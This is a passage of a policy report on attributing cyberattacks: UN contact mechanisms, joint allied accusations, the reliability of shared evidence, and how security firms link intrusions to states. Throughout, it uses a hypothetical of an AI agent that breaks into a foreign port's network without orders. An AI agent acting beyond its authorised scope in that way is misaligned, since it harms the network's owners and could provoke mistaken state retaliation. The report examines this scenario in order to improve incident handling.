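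Several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the big military alliances, are also wary of accusations, though for different reasons. According to a UN transcript of the July 2026 debate on confidence-building, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate asked states to establish the facts rigorously and avoid premature accusations. He warned that without reliable channels of communication, a technical incident could become a political crisis. Iran wanted the UN to examine "false flag operations and fabricated attribution", and said it had raised the subject for years without getting it into the agreed reports. In the same speech, its delegate blamed the United States and Israel for more than a hundred cyberattacks a day during fighting in February 2026. He listed the targets and the kinds of attack, but did not explain how Iran had identified the attackers.

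### The directory of contacts

The most concrete product of the negotiations is the Global Points of Contact Directory. It is meant to give a government someone to call when a serious incident appears to involve another country. Under the draft rules that the OEWG (2023) chair circulated, participation is voluntary, and a state may nominate diplomatic and technical contacts. It can list either an office or a named person, with a telephone number and e-mail address. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the directory.

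Support for the global directory of contacts crosses the usual political divisions. *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, found that Russia and other governments had made similar proposals to build on existing regional contacts. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reports that 92 states, a little under half of the UN's members, had nominated contacts by the launch on 9 May 2024. The number had passed 120 by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). If B had not nominated a contact, A would have to find another way to reach it.

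There is no fixed list of permitted questions. The UN Secretariat has drafted a model message, and member states agreed in 2025 that technical requests should be factual and objective. They also wanted the template to remain voluntary, so that paperwork would not delay an urgent call. The 2021 experts had suggested that such templates set out the technical data and the nature of the request, but still let a government send a request when some of the information is missing. A could therefore send B the time of the intrusion and the address it came from, and ask B to trace the operator and preserve its logs. A would not need a theory about the cause to make this request, which B could refuse.

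The Secretariat tests the directory every six months by sending each contact a "ping". UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023) explains that this test measures how long the contact takes to respond. It cannot show whether the person who answers could persuade B's ministries to look for the firm, or would be allowed to tell A what the ministries found. Simulation exercises are closer to a real incident. Diplomats and technical staff practised using the directory over four days in March 2025 and learned how their roles differ. The OEWG asked for further exercises at regular intervals.

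No public account has emerged of a government using the directory in a real incident, though a successful exchange might well stay confidential. But delegates at the July 2026 meeting still spoke of real use as something to work towards. Argentina's delegate said that the directory's success would depend not only on ping tests but also on states having enough confidence in it to use it when circumstances require. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the European Union sees the directory as most useful where governments have no bilateral or regional contacts. Rivals that already have a bilateral line would probably try that first.

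Vanuatu's delegate said that in small states the same handful of officials may have to run the UN directory, a separate round-the-clock network under the cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and the links between emergency response teams. The delegate asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose, and argued that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

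Tonga's recent experience suggests that familiar partners can matter more than a directory. In June 2025 a ransomware attack encrypted its national health information system, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. In 2026 Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly attributed the attack to an affiliate of a known ransomware group. Tonga's delegate credited relationships built before the crisis and said the country was still completing its own directory entry. The case shows that governments can formally attribute an incident to a non-state actor, but the public attribution still came at least six months after the attack. The case was also politically easier than the port would be, because the three governments were already partners and did not have to convince a rival.

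### The Global Mechanism and AI

A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the OEWG. Global Partners Digital (2026), an advocacy group, describes a five-year cycle with two meetings a year, each lasting a week, one for all subjects and one for two specialised groups. One group deals with specific security challenges and the other with helping countries improve their skills and institutions. Neither has a mandate to investigate incidents, and all decisions still require consensus.

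Procedural disputes took up time in the Global Mechanism's first months. At the opening session in March 2026, Russia objected to the way the chair had been chosen but did not block her election, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Iran and Russia then asked for changes to the agenda. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help lead the specialised groups. The July meeting still went ahead, with debates on threats, norms, law, confidence-building and assistance. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the specialised groups for 7–11 December 2026.

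Governments have also disputed who else may take part. Companies and research groups hold much of the evidence in cyber cases, but a single state's objection can block an organisation's accreditation to the main meetings unless the members later agree to admit it. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than thirty organisations and experts protested in July about an "unprecedented number of objections". NAIIS, itself a non-governmental participant, called the chair's wish to involve such organisations in the specialised groups debatable. If the Mechanism ever discussed an AI company's agent, the company might be excluded from the discussion.

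AI has come up in the Mechanism's discussions mainly as a tool for attackers. The OEWG's final report of 2025 warned that AI models make malicious activity easier, for example by generating harmful software, and called for AI systems to be safe and secure. In July 2026 the Dutch delegate said that the growing use of AI agents was accelerating these threats. The International Committee of the Red Cross came closer to the problem of lost control when it warned of indiscriminate attacks and "uncontrolled escalation" as states and other groups build AI into their cyber operations, but it was still concerned with operations that somebody had chosen to launch. None of these contributions dealt with an agent that enters a foreign network without being told to.

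New Zealand's delegate noted that other UN processes already deal with AI governance, and proposed that the Mechanism concentrate on what AI means for cyber security. An AI agent's accidental intrusion would fit within that scope. According to a UN transcript, Thailand suggested AI and security as a topic for the group on skills and institutions. The Mechanism could also set up a temporary group if no government objected.

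A simpler option would be to use an AI accident as the scenario for one of the directory's simulation exercises. The player for country A would have a port's logs and an address in country B, and the player for B would have to find the firm, get its records and decide what to share. The organisers could time each step, which the ping tests don't do.

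## Joint attributions by allied governments

A government dissatisfied with the UN's slow progress can accuse another state itself, alone or with allies. Western governments have increasingly coordinated their accusations since 2017, according to Kenny, who examined seven such cases. A joint attribution doesn't require a treaty, permanent staff or the accused state's consent.

### From shared intelligence to a public statement

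The government that knows most about the intrusion usually starts the process. Its intelligence agencies reach a conclusion and share some of the evidence with partners, who compare it with any evidence of their own. Officials then negotiate the wording and release date of the statement. Each government decides whether to make the accusation in its own name, endorse another government's, or only express concern.

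New Zealand's statements about cyber attacks have differed in how far they relied on its own evidence. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, the head of its signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, said only that he was "concerned at international reports" linking North Korea to the attack. He cited American and British analysis in GCSB's *New Zealand concerned at North Korean cyber activity*. In October 2018, GCSB's *Malicious cyber activity attributed to Russia* described an attribution process that used both partners' material and the agency's own analysis. The agency found it "highly likely" that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was behind a series of intrusions. When several countries blamed Russia in 2020 for an attack on Georgian websites, the agency "noted the attributions" and condemned the behaviour, as GCSB's *New Zealand condemns malicious cyber activity against Georgia*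 reports. In July 2025 the foreign minister echoed a British accusation against the GRU on the day Britain made it, according to Inside Government's *NZ joins international condemnation of Russian cyber attacks* (2025). Only in October 2018 did New Zealand clearly claim to have checked the evidence against its own, though a newspaper might count it among the accusers each time.

Governments also join for reasons unconnected with evidence. Ariel Levite and June Lee write in the joint American and Chinese volume *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) that some allies dislike naming attackers but do it in deference to American requests. Governments have practical reasons to stay out, too. For example, if a government describes an attack as an act of war, insurers might refuse to pay the country's businesses for the damage.

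### The European Union's procedure

The United States prefers to assemble a new group of allies for each case, whereas the European Union has a standing procedure. Isabella Brunner described this procedure at the Chatham House workshop that Kenny summarised. The EU's "cyber diplomacy toolbox" of June 2017 includes diplomatic protests, dialogue, public condemnation and sanctions. Some of these measures require the EU to identify a responsible state. The EU distinguishes firm attributions from less firm ones, but Brunner found no explanation of the difference. Some early papers expressed uncertainty as percentages, but member governments still decide whether to accuse anyone.

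In May 2019 the EU added a sanctions regime for cyberattacks that lets it freeze the funds of people and organisations and ban individuals from entering. Every member government must agree to each name on the sanctions list. A sanctioned person can appeal to the European Court of Justice, which has removed people from other EU sanctions lists because the stated reasons were inadequate. The EU's lawyers therefore need evidence that they can defend in court and show to all the member governments, so a case built mainly on one country's secret intelligence may not be usable. The list was still empty in January 2020, but the EU has since added names to it.

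The EU treats sanctions on a person or organisation as separate from holding a foreign state responsible, so it could in principle freeze a hacking group's money without deciding whether a government had directed the group. These sanctions therefore suit attacks by criminals better than most joint statements do, but the EU cannot use them to announce that a suspected government is innocent.

### NotPetya

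NotPetya disrupted banks, power companies, airports and metro services in Ukraine before it spread abroad in June 2017. It looked like ransomware but was meant to cause damage. Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark made statements within a week. In the volume by Levite and colleagues, the Chinese scholar Xu Manshu lists these six countries, while the American analyst Jon Bateman counts seven.

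The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* shows how ministers moved from a technical finding to a political one. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and ministers combined this assessment with "the broader context" to blame the Kremlin. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* later defined "almost certainly" as a probability of at least 95%. Australia based its judgment on advice from its own agencies and on consultation with the United States and Britain, according to the Australian Government (2018). GCSB's *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack* credited the finding to the agency's "international partners". GCSB's director said that these partners had "credible intelligence" (RNZ's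 *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018)), and SecurityWeek inferred that New Zealand had relied on them entirely.

The accusers published very little evidence. Sophos News (2018), a security company's site, complained that they had offered no technical evidence against Russia except that NotPetya seemed to be aimed at Ukraine. Newshub's *Russia denies attempted cyber-attack on New Zealand* (2018) reported that the Russian president's spokesman "categorically" rejected the accusation as unsubstantiated. TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) quoted the Russian embassy in London as saying it was "not backed by any evidence". Indictments often contain much more detail, but the United States did not charge Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks until October 2020, more than two and a half years after the joint statements.

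NotPetya also damaged Russian businesses, so it probably spread further than its makers wanted. Britain still condemned the "reckless release" of a program whose design was indiscriminate. A government whose military lost control of an AI agent could expect the same response.

The accusation came almost eight months after the attack, which was a fairly typical delay.

| Incident | Date | First official public accusation by the US or UK | Approximate delay |
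|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | May 2017 | December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
| Attempted intrusion at the British Foreign Office | March 2018 | October 2018 | 7 months |
| Attack on Georgian websites and broadcasters | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months |

Investigation accounts for only part of the delay. The Washington Times (2018) relayed a report that the CIA had concluded with "high confidence" by November 2017 that Russia was responsible for NotPetya. The public statements came about three months later. Governments may have spent some of that time persuading allies or protecting sources, and some choosing a convenient moment.

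### Microsoft Exchange and later cases

On 19 July 2021 the United States accused China's Ministry of State Security of a hacking campaign that included attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used e-mail server. The Exchange hack had been public knowledge for months. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the EU and NATO joined in, and American officials called the group unprecedented. NATO had never condemned Chinese cyber activity until then. The EU's statement was more cautious than the American one, saying that the activity had come from China's territory but not that China's government had carried it out.

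The White House also pointed to a newly unsealed indictment of hackers from the ministry and contrasted the alleged conduct with China's promises not to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. An American official told reporters that "no one action can change China's behavior". Chinese officials and experts generally dismiss such accusations as unproven, and China has since answered some with technical accusations of its own.

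Two later cases differed in the kind of evidence that outsiders could see. In 2022 the EU, the United States, Britain and others blamed Russia for an attack on the satellite company Viasat. The attack had cut off modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe just as Russian troops invaded, so outsiders could see that Russia stood to gain. In 2025 technical agencies of the United States and its allies issued an advisory on Salt Typhoon, a group that had broken into telecommunications companies. The advisory linked the intrusions to named Chinese companies and gave network operators detailed signs to search for. Operators could check their own records for these signs, but a match would show only that they had the same intruder, not who had sent it.

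### Why signatures are not separate confirmations

Suppose an observer thinks, before seeing any evidence, that there is a 10% chance that a certain government ordered an intrusion. An intelligence agency accuses the government if it finds a type of evidence that turns up in 90% of cases where the government is guilty and 10% of cases where it is innocent. In 100 cases like this, the government would be guilty in 10 and innocent in 90. The agency would accuse it correctly nine times and wrongly nine times, so an accusation has a 50% chance of being right.

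A second agency with equally good but entirely separate evidence would confirm about eight of the first agency's nine correct accusations and only one of its nine mistaken ones. When both agencies agree, the chance of guilt is 90%. If a third such agency also agrees, it is about 99%. But if the other two governments have only read the first agency's report and trust it, they will sign all eighteen accusations. The chance of guilt then stays at 50%, however many more governments sign on the same basis.

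The same calculation is quicker with odds, the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence. The starting odds are 1 to 9. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent.

| Evidence behind the statement | Odds of guilt | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1/9 × 9 = 1 | 50% |
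| Two independent sources | 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9 | 90% |
| Three independent sources | 1/9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81 | about 99% |
| Three governments relying on one source | 1/9 × 9 = 1 | 50% |
| One source, plus weak separate evidence from two other governments (each twice as likely under guilt) | 1/9 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 80% |

Most real cases probably resemble the last row. The six governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya did not have six independent sources, but Australia's agencies may have had some evidence of their own. A partner with no new evidence can still help by finding a mistake in the first government's reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this checking took place unless the governments disclose it. A joint statement would be more informative if each signatory said whether it had done its own analysis, as New Zealand did in October 2018.

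A single source may also be much more reliable than the example assumes. Bateman found no American public attribution to a government that later proved wrong, and he argues that leaks and contradictory reports from private companies discourage false claims. But his search could find only mistakes that had come to light, and much of the evidence remains secret.

### What the United States wants from an accusation

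Bateman cites a survey of fifteen senior American career professionals, who most often gave deterrence as the reason for public attribution. Exposure, combined with sanctions and indictments, is meant to make governments abandon certain kinds of attack. It may also discourage individual hackers, who could lose the chance to travel or to work for legitimate companies. Many American experts doubt that accusations deter much. After repeated American pressure, China agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Officials and security firms reported that Chinese espionage against American targets declined, but it later returned to its earlier level.

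Other purposes are to warn potential victims, to show which behaviour the United States considers unacceptable, and to satisfy voters and companies that want the government to respond. Joint statements also help to organise allies. An American official said the Exchange accusation had helped build support for sharing information about threats. Additional signatories are useful for this purpose even if they add no evidence, so Washington can gain a great deal politically from a statement by countries that have checked very little.

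### The Chinese critique

Levite and colleagues brought together researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Xu objects to joint attribution, arguing that a government with too little public evidence can gain credibility by joining a coalition, but the coalition must still identify the disguised attackers, link them to people in the accused country and persuade the public without revealing how it knows.

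Fan Yang, a lawyer at Xiamen University, criticizes "ill-substantiated" public attribution, which blames a state without a sound legal argument or adequate evidence, rather than public attribution as such. In figures he cites for 2015 to 2020, the five countries that accused others most often were the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). In the same figures, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were blamed for 75% of state-sponsored operations. This pattern could reflect bias, but it could also reflect who carries out the attacks and who can detect them.

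Fan wants accusers to offer "clear and convincing" evidence that others can cross-check. The standard would depend on the charge's seriousness and purpose. This goes well beyond the UN's agreement that accusations should be substantiated. He also points out that international law has no clear penalty for a false accusation when the accuser takes no further action, even if the accusation harms the accused state's reputation.

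Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes also accuses the United States of hypocrisy for condemning forms of espionage that it practises. The US director of national intelligence lent this some support after the theft of US government personnel records in 2015, when he named China as the leading suspect and said, "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Hypocrisy is a good reason to question the moral tone of an accusation, but it has no bearing on whether the accusation is true.

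The American reply on evidence is that China's government controls its networks well enough to know whether it is guilty, and should not expect anyone to reveal their best sources. This may be reasonable when the suspect is an intelligence agency, but it would be wrong in the port example, where even the firm did not connect its agent to the intrusion until day 15. If A and its allies accused B on day 10, officials in B could honestly deny it without knowing what had happened.

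### The joint recommendations

The two groups agreed on seven recommendations, although they did not negotiate every word. The most useful one for an accident is a period of private consultation. The victim would take its complaint to the suspected state, which would investigate, report back and say what it had done to prevent a repeat. If that state showed no good will within a specified time, the victim could go public. In his own chapter, Fan proposes making this consultation mandatory and confidential, like the first stage of a trade dispute at the World Trade Organization.

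In the port case, A could contact B privately on day 4 and agree to wait until, say, day 40. That would give the firm enough time to find its logs and investigators enough time to conclude, on day 36, that no government was involved. The American participants thought it unrealistic to expect Washington to give up public accusations without a credible assurance that China would act on private ones. A guilty government could also use the delay to destroy evidence, so A would need B to preserve the firm's logs at the start.

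Several other recommendations would make accusations easier to judge. Accusers should say which law, norm or agreement the suspect has broken. Countries should get better at tracing attacks, and they should discuss the consequences for a state that retaliates on unsubstantiated claims. Another recommendation is regular high-level dialogue. As part of it, the United States could sometimes announce that it knows which state was behind an attack without naming that state. China and the United States should develop rules for careful espionage, for instance to limit the spread of hacking tools beyond their targets. The last recommendation is a joint effort against ransomware, which harms both countries and causes relatively little friction between them.

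Lu's own chapter goes further than the joint list by supporting an attribution regime within the United Nations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Microsoft had used the same model in 2016. Lu does not explain how China would give inspectors access to its networks.

### Clearing a state

There is no well-known case of allied governments jointly announcing that no state was responsible for a suspected state attack. The nearest recent example is the 2026 joint statement on the ransomware attack in Tonga, but it was not a response to an accusation against a government.

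Individual governments have made provisional statements that reduced suspicion of a state attack, as the United States did in 2021. On 7 May the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline after a ransomware attack. On 10 May the FBI confirmed that the attackers had used ransomware called DarkSide. President Biden said that there was so far no evidence of Russian involvement, though there was evidence that the attackers were in Russia, and that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this". He made this statement within three days of the shutdown, far less time than allies usually take to accuse a state.

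Xu quotes the American president's statement but still suggests that if the US military had attacked Russian systems, the ransomware attacks that followed could logically be understood as Russian retaliation. Xu offers no evidence that Russia ordered them. The president had little reason to protect Russia from blame, which should have made his statement more credible, but "no evidence so far" does not rule out that Russia ordered the attacks.

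Allies may also disagree about whether a security flaw has an innocent explanation. Levite and Lee mention a 2018 British government report that traced security flaws in equipment from the Chinese company Huawei to poor engineering and an inadequate security culture. American officials had widely asserted a more sinister cause. If the United States and Britain had been obliged to issue a joint finding, they might not have produced one.

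Most of the purposes Bateman describes give governments little reason to clear a rival. Clearing a rival does not deter attacks, and governments may fear embarrassment if new evidence of guilt appears later. Levite and Lee also argue that the government of a closely monitored country probably at least tolerates hackers who work there. An AI firm in such a country might therefore struggle to persuade foreigners that the government did not know what the firm's agent was doing.

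Levite and Lee warn that officials who first describe an event as possibly malicious find it harder to credibly rule out malice later, even if the cause was a fault or a human error. If A's allies had publicly condemned B on day 10, they would have had to retract their accusation before they could help A accept the finding of day 36.

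## Security firms and research groups as attributors

Private security firms often name the government behind an intrusion before other governments do. In the sample Grindal and colleagues examined, most public attributions came from private organisations alone. These firms cannot intercept phone calls or compel anyone to hand over records, but they see evidence few governments could collect, drawn from many victims.

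### What a firm can see

A victim that hires a security firm gives it access to logs and copies of hard drives. The firm also collects samples of malicious programs through its protective software on other customers' machines. Attackers usually hide their location by working through hijacked computers, and a firm that gains access to one of those computers can watch them log in. The firm may then notice that an intruder at a bank is using the same server that a thief used against a law firm in another country a year earlier.

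Analysts sort related intrusions into groups. *APT1* (2013), a report by Mandiant, an American firm that investigates breaches, compares this to linking burglaries by how the thief opened the safe. Shared use of a program that anyone can download is weak evidence that two intrusions are connected. A shared custom-made backdoor, or hidden way into a machine, is much stronger evidence, though usually not enough on its own. Grindal and colleagues quote a practical test: if a set of clues keeps predicting new intrusions, the analysts probably chose it well. But a set of clues can pass that test without anyone knowing who the intruders are. To identify them, firms also consider their language, working hours, targets and skill, some of which an attacker can fake.

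### Mandiant and Unit 61398

In 2010 Mandiant said there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in the intrusions the firm was investigating. In 2013 it blamed Unit 61398 of the Chinese army for stealing data from at least 141 organisations since 2006.

Mandiant's best evidence concerned the intruders' location. The intruders ran a program on hijacked computers that forwarded a victim's traffic to an address they typed in. Mandiant recorded 767 uses of the program with 614 different addresses, 613 of which belonged to four blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai. It also recorded 1,905 remote desktop logins by intruders to their servers, 97% of them with a keyboard set to simplified Chinese. Some intruders exposed their personal accounts by using the same servers to reach Facebook and Twitter, which China blocks.

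The link to the army was more circumstantial. Unit 61398 had a twelve-storey building in Pudong, the district served by two of the four address blocks. The unit required staff to know English and computer security, and China Telecom had given it special fibre-optic lines for national defence. Mandiant thought that one hacker's password, "2j3c1k", stood for second bureau, third division, first section, and Unit 61398 was the second bureau of its department.

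Mandiant acknowledged one "unlikely" alternative, that a secret organisation with similar resources was doing similar work right outside the unit's gates. It did not consider more ordinary possibilities, such as a contractor working for the unit or for another agency. Whether the unit or a contractor carried out the thefts might not matter legally if the unit had ordered them.

Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical traces, such as domain names and file hashes, so that other companies could search their own networks. It also released videos of the intruders at work. Readers could check whether the same group had entered their networks, but they had to trust Mandiant's records of where the group logged in from. China dismissed the report as "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China*.

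In May 2014 an American grand jury charged five officers of Unit 61398 in *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), a federal case in western Pennsylvania. Mandiant had already linked Wang Dong to his alias, UglyGorilla. The indictment also lists hugesoft.org and several other domain names from Mandiant's report. The defendants' aliases in the indictment do not include DOTA or SuperHard, the other two hackers Mandiant had described.

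The prosecutors added evidence that, at one internet service, the hackers typically switched their domains on at the start of the Shanghai business day and off at lunchtime, in the evening and at weekends. The indictment also alleges that the unit assigned one officer to build a secret database for a state-owned steel company.

These details support Mandiant's conclusion, but no trial has tested them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* states that an indictment is only an accusation. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the prosecutors relied on Mandiant's report, which had been public for more than a year.

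### CrowdStrike and the Democratic National Committee

Another American firm, CrowdStrike, began investigating the Democratic National Committee's network on 1 May 2016. CrowdStrike (2020) reports that it immediately recognised two groups it knew from attacks on other customers, Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear. That month it concluded that both were affiliated with Russian intelligence. Its first duty was to its client, so it spent the next few weeks planning how to remove the groups from the network. On 13 June it told the FBI that it had identified Russian hackers. It published its findings the next day with the committee's permission, almost four months before the US government accused Russia.

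CrowdStrike expressed high confidence that the intruders were Russian, but it was less certain about what they had taken. It had no sensor to record data leaving the network, and its executive Shawn Henry told Congress that the evidence of theft was circumstantial. The special counsel's investigation later concluded that a Russian military unit had stolen thousands of documents from the committee and a related Democratic organisation.

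The day after CrowdStrike published its findings, a blogger calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed credit for the intrusion and posted documents. CrowdStrike replied the same day that this did not weaken its case against Russia, although it was still examining where the documents had come from. American prosecutors later alleged that Russian officers had invented Guccifer 2.0. CrowdStrike was probably right, but it might also have disbelieved a private hacker who really had carried out the intrusion.

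The committee and the FBI disagreed about whether the bureau had asked for access to the servers. A committee spokesman told BuzzFeed News that the FBI never asked, according to OODA Loop's *The FBI Never Asked For Access To Hacked Computer Servers*. FBI director James Comey told senators in January 2017 that the bureau had made "multiple requests at different levels", CBS News reported. He said he did not know why the committee had refused, according to The Hill's *Comey*.

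CrowdStrike made exact copies of the machines' hard drives and memory and gave forensic evidence to the FBI. Investigators routinely work from such copies, partly because restarting a machine erases its memory. In a later hearing, reposted by Johnson's Russia List, Comey said that having the machines themselves was always best, but that his specialists considered what they received "an appropriate substitute".

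The copies resolved most of the technical objection. But the FBI still depended on CrowdStrike, which was working for the victim, to choose what to copy and to copy it completely, which made the finding easier to attack politically. In 2019 President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate CrowdStrike, as SecurityWeek reported, and false claims spread that the firm had a Ukrainian owner.

### Citizen Lab, Kaspersky and the Chinese reports

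Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studies digital attacks on activists, journalists and other members of civil society. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, describes the Lab's investigation of a digital attack on Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. In October 2018 the Lab reported that his phone was infected with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It concluded with high confidence that the spyware's operator was associated with the Saudi government.

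The Lab found the infection because it was already studying how governments used NSO's products against their critics, not because a customer had asked for help. Its researchers look for the servers that control commercial spyware, which they located in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018. They can use a server to infer which government may be using the spyware but not whom it is watching, so they also need evidence from victims. NSO says it sells only to governments, so a government is the natural suspect when researchers find Pegasus on a phone. Finding an AI agent does not narrow the suspects in this way if anyone can rent the model behind it.

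The Russian firm Kaspersky has exposed operations that many people attribute to Western governments. In 2015 it described a highly skilled group it called Equation, and found technical links between the group and Stuxnet, the program that had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many readers suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA), but Kaspersky did not name a government. It has also published research on Turla, a Russian-speaking group, so it does not avoid all research that might implicate Russia.

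In 2020 the Chinese security firm 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for eleven years. It matched malicious programs found in China with CIA tools published by WikiLeaks, and said the hackers had used them before the leak. The timing matters because other hackers can reuse stolen tools. Grindal and colleagues note that Russia, North Korea and Iran reportedly reused EternalBlue, an attack method attributed to the NSA. In 2022, 360 and China's national virus emergency centre accused the NSA of breaking into a university in Xi'an. Their evidence included activity that followed American working hours and holidays.

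If activity during Shanghai office hours is evidence against Unit 61398, activity during American office hours should also carry some weight. But the Chinese accusations are harder to check because they have usually come with fewer samples and technical traces. The virus emergency centre belongs to the Chinese state, so its support for 360 is not independent confirmation.

| Investigation | Who was blamed | What outsiders could examine | What they had to trust |
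|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2013 | A Chinese army unit | More than 3,000 technical traces and public information about the unit | The login records from Shanghai |
| CrowdStrike, 2016 | Two groups linked to Russian intelligence | Its account of the hackers' methods; the FBI also received copies of drives | Earlier work linking the groups to Russia |
| Citizen Lab, 2018 | An operator associated with Saudi Arabia | A named victim and a published explanation | Data from the phone and servers |
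| Kaspersky, 2015 | A group, but no government | Technical traces of the programs | The identities of most victims |
| 360 and the virus emergency centre, 2020–2022 | The CIA and the NSA | Comparisons with leaked tools and some technical details | Most of the logs and samples |

### Which attacks firms report

Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018. Security firms wrote 629 of them and independent research centres wrote 71. Of the firms' reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society: 22 as the main subject, 30 as a secondary subject and 30 in passing. Eight of the firms' reports tracked attacks with commercial spyware, and two of those mentioned civil society.

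The researchers also examined what firms had written about groups known to attack activists. Of 57 commercial reports on Fancy Bear, 15 mentioned civil society, although one firm had found that 36% of the targets in a 2016 campaign were activists, journalists and the like. None of five reports on a group called Tropic Trooper mentioned civil society, but one listed the address "tibetnews[.]today" among its technical traces, which suggested that the group was interested in Tibetans.

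The firms' reports on attacks against civil society made 40 attributions to a state, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to other governments, including Ethiopia and Mexico. These numbers are small, and Citizen Lab looks for the kind of attack that firms were accused of neglecting. Deibert directs the Lab, and all three of the study's detailed cases came from its work. The authors accept that independent research has its own bias and that their statistics cannot prove why firms leave cases out. Some firms may not see attacks on people who cannot afford their services.

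Coverage appears to have improved since then. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites a Microsoft finding that charities and think tanks were the second most frequent targets of state-sponsored hackers in 2023, after the technology sector.

### Customers, marketing and home governments

Customers are the first influence on which cases are selected, because they decide whether the public hears about an attack. CrowdStrike works under strict confidentiality rules and says customers rarely let it publish. Before 2013, Mandiant also had a policy of not disclosing information about such attacks. Its paying customers received the APT1 traces before everyone else. Publication also warns the attackers, who can then change their methods.

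Firms that do publish are partly advertising. A researcher who was then at Kaspersky called the purpose a "PR-coup", meant to attract subscribers and earn the industry's respect. Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that firms therefore prefer cases with an unusual method, an important victim and a notorious attacker. They based these criteria on published statements, earlier research and one formal interview, so it is uncertain how much each criterion matters. Mandiant's announcement had a promotional tone. In *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, Mcwhorter (2013) called the report "unprecedented".

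Home governments affect the choice less directly. They buy security services, and a firm that exposes their secret operations may lose contracts or face retaliation. The firm's other customers also want to know about their own country's adversaries. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) found that the US government and American firms were the leading public attributors, but its source was in English, so it may have missed accusations made in Chinese. A country would probably get a fuller picture by comparing American, Russian and Chinese reports than by relying on any one of them, though it could still miss attacks that none of the firms wanted to publish.

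### A partial substitute for an attribution body

Security firms already do much of the technical work that RAND wanted its Global Cyber Attribution Consortium to do. They keep records across cases and publish traces that others can use. Competitors sometimes check their conclusions, as Fidelis and FireEye did after CrowdStrike blamed Russia. Firms can also be quick. CrowdStrike reached its conclusion within a month, much faster than most governments make public accusations.

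Security firms and research groups don't offer the investigation open to any victim, or the right of reply for the accused, that RAND's plan promised. A firm mainly investigates for clients who can pay. It can also choose which attackers to expose, as Mandiant did when it selected one of more than twenty groups it had traced to China. Citizen Lab partly fills the gap by helping people whom commercial firms neglect, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot* points out that independent centres have limited money and staff. Neither a firm nor a research group is obliged to announce that a suspected government was innocent.

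### An operator of a new kind

A security firm would have a fairly strong commercial incentive to report an AI agent that broke into a network without orders, once the firm knew what it had found. The story would be new, and the firm could sell protection against similar incidents. A subscription service that tracks named state groups could add rogue agents to its list.

It is more likely to go wrong before then. Mandiant writes that a group is "ultimately defined by people and not by methodology", but analysts have to infer the people from their methods. If two unrelated companies used the same AI model, their agents might leave such similar traces that analysts mistook them for one organisation. CrowdStrike treated the intruders' skill and their constant efforts to avoid detection as signs of a state, but a capable agent could show both without any government's help. Analysts who mostly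 track Russian and Chinese groups may also be inclined to attribute a sophisticated intrusion to one of them, especially if it comes from an address in the expected country.

A careful firm would leave the culprit unidentified until it had better evidence. A report that names no culprit would be less useful for marketing and might not appear in statistics on attribution. Derian-Toth and colleagues, for example, define public attribution as linking a state to an operation, so a finding that no state was involved would not qualify.

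In the port example, a security firm working for the port could study what the agent did there but not the instructions it had received in country B. On day 10, when country A is considering retaliation, the firm could honestly report only that it did not know who was responsible. To find out, it would need records from the company that ran the agent, or perhaps from the developer of the AI model.

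## Incident response teams and shared forensic standards

In the port example, a security firm hired by the port can't get the most useful records because they are in country B. A computer emergency response team (CERT) in country A might get some of them by asking its counterpart in B. CERTs, many of which call themselves CSIRTs, routinely exchange technical information across borders, mostly without deciding who is to blame.

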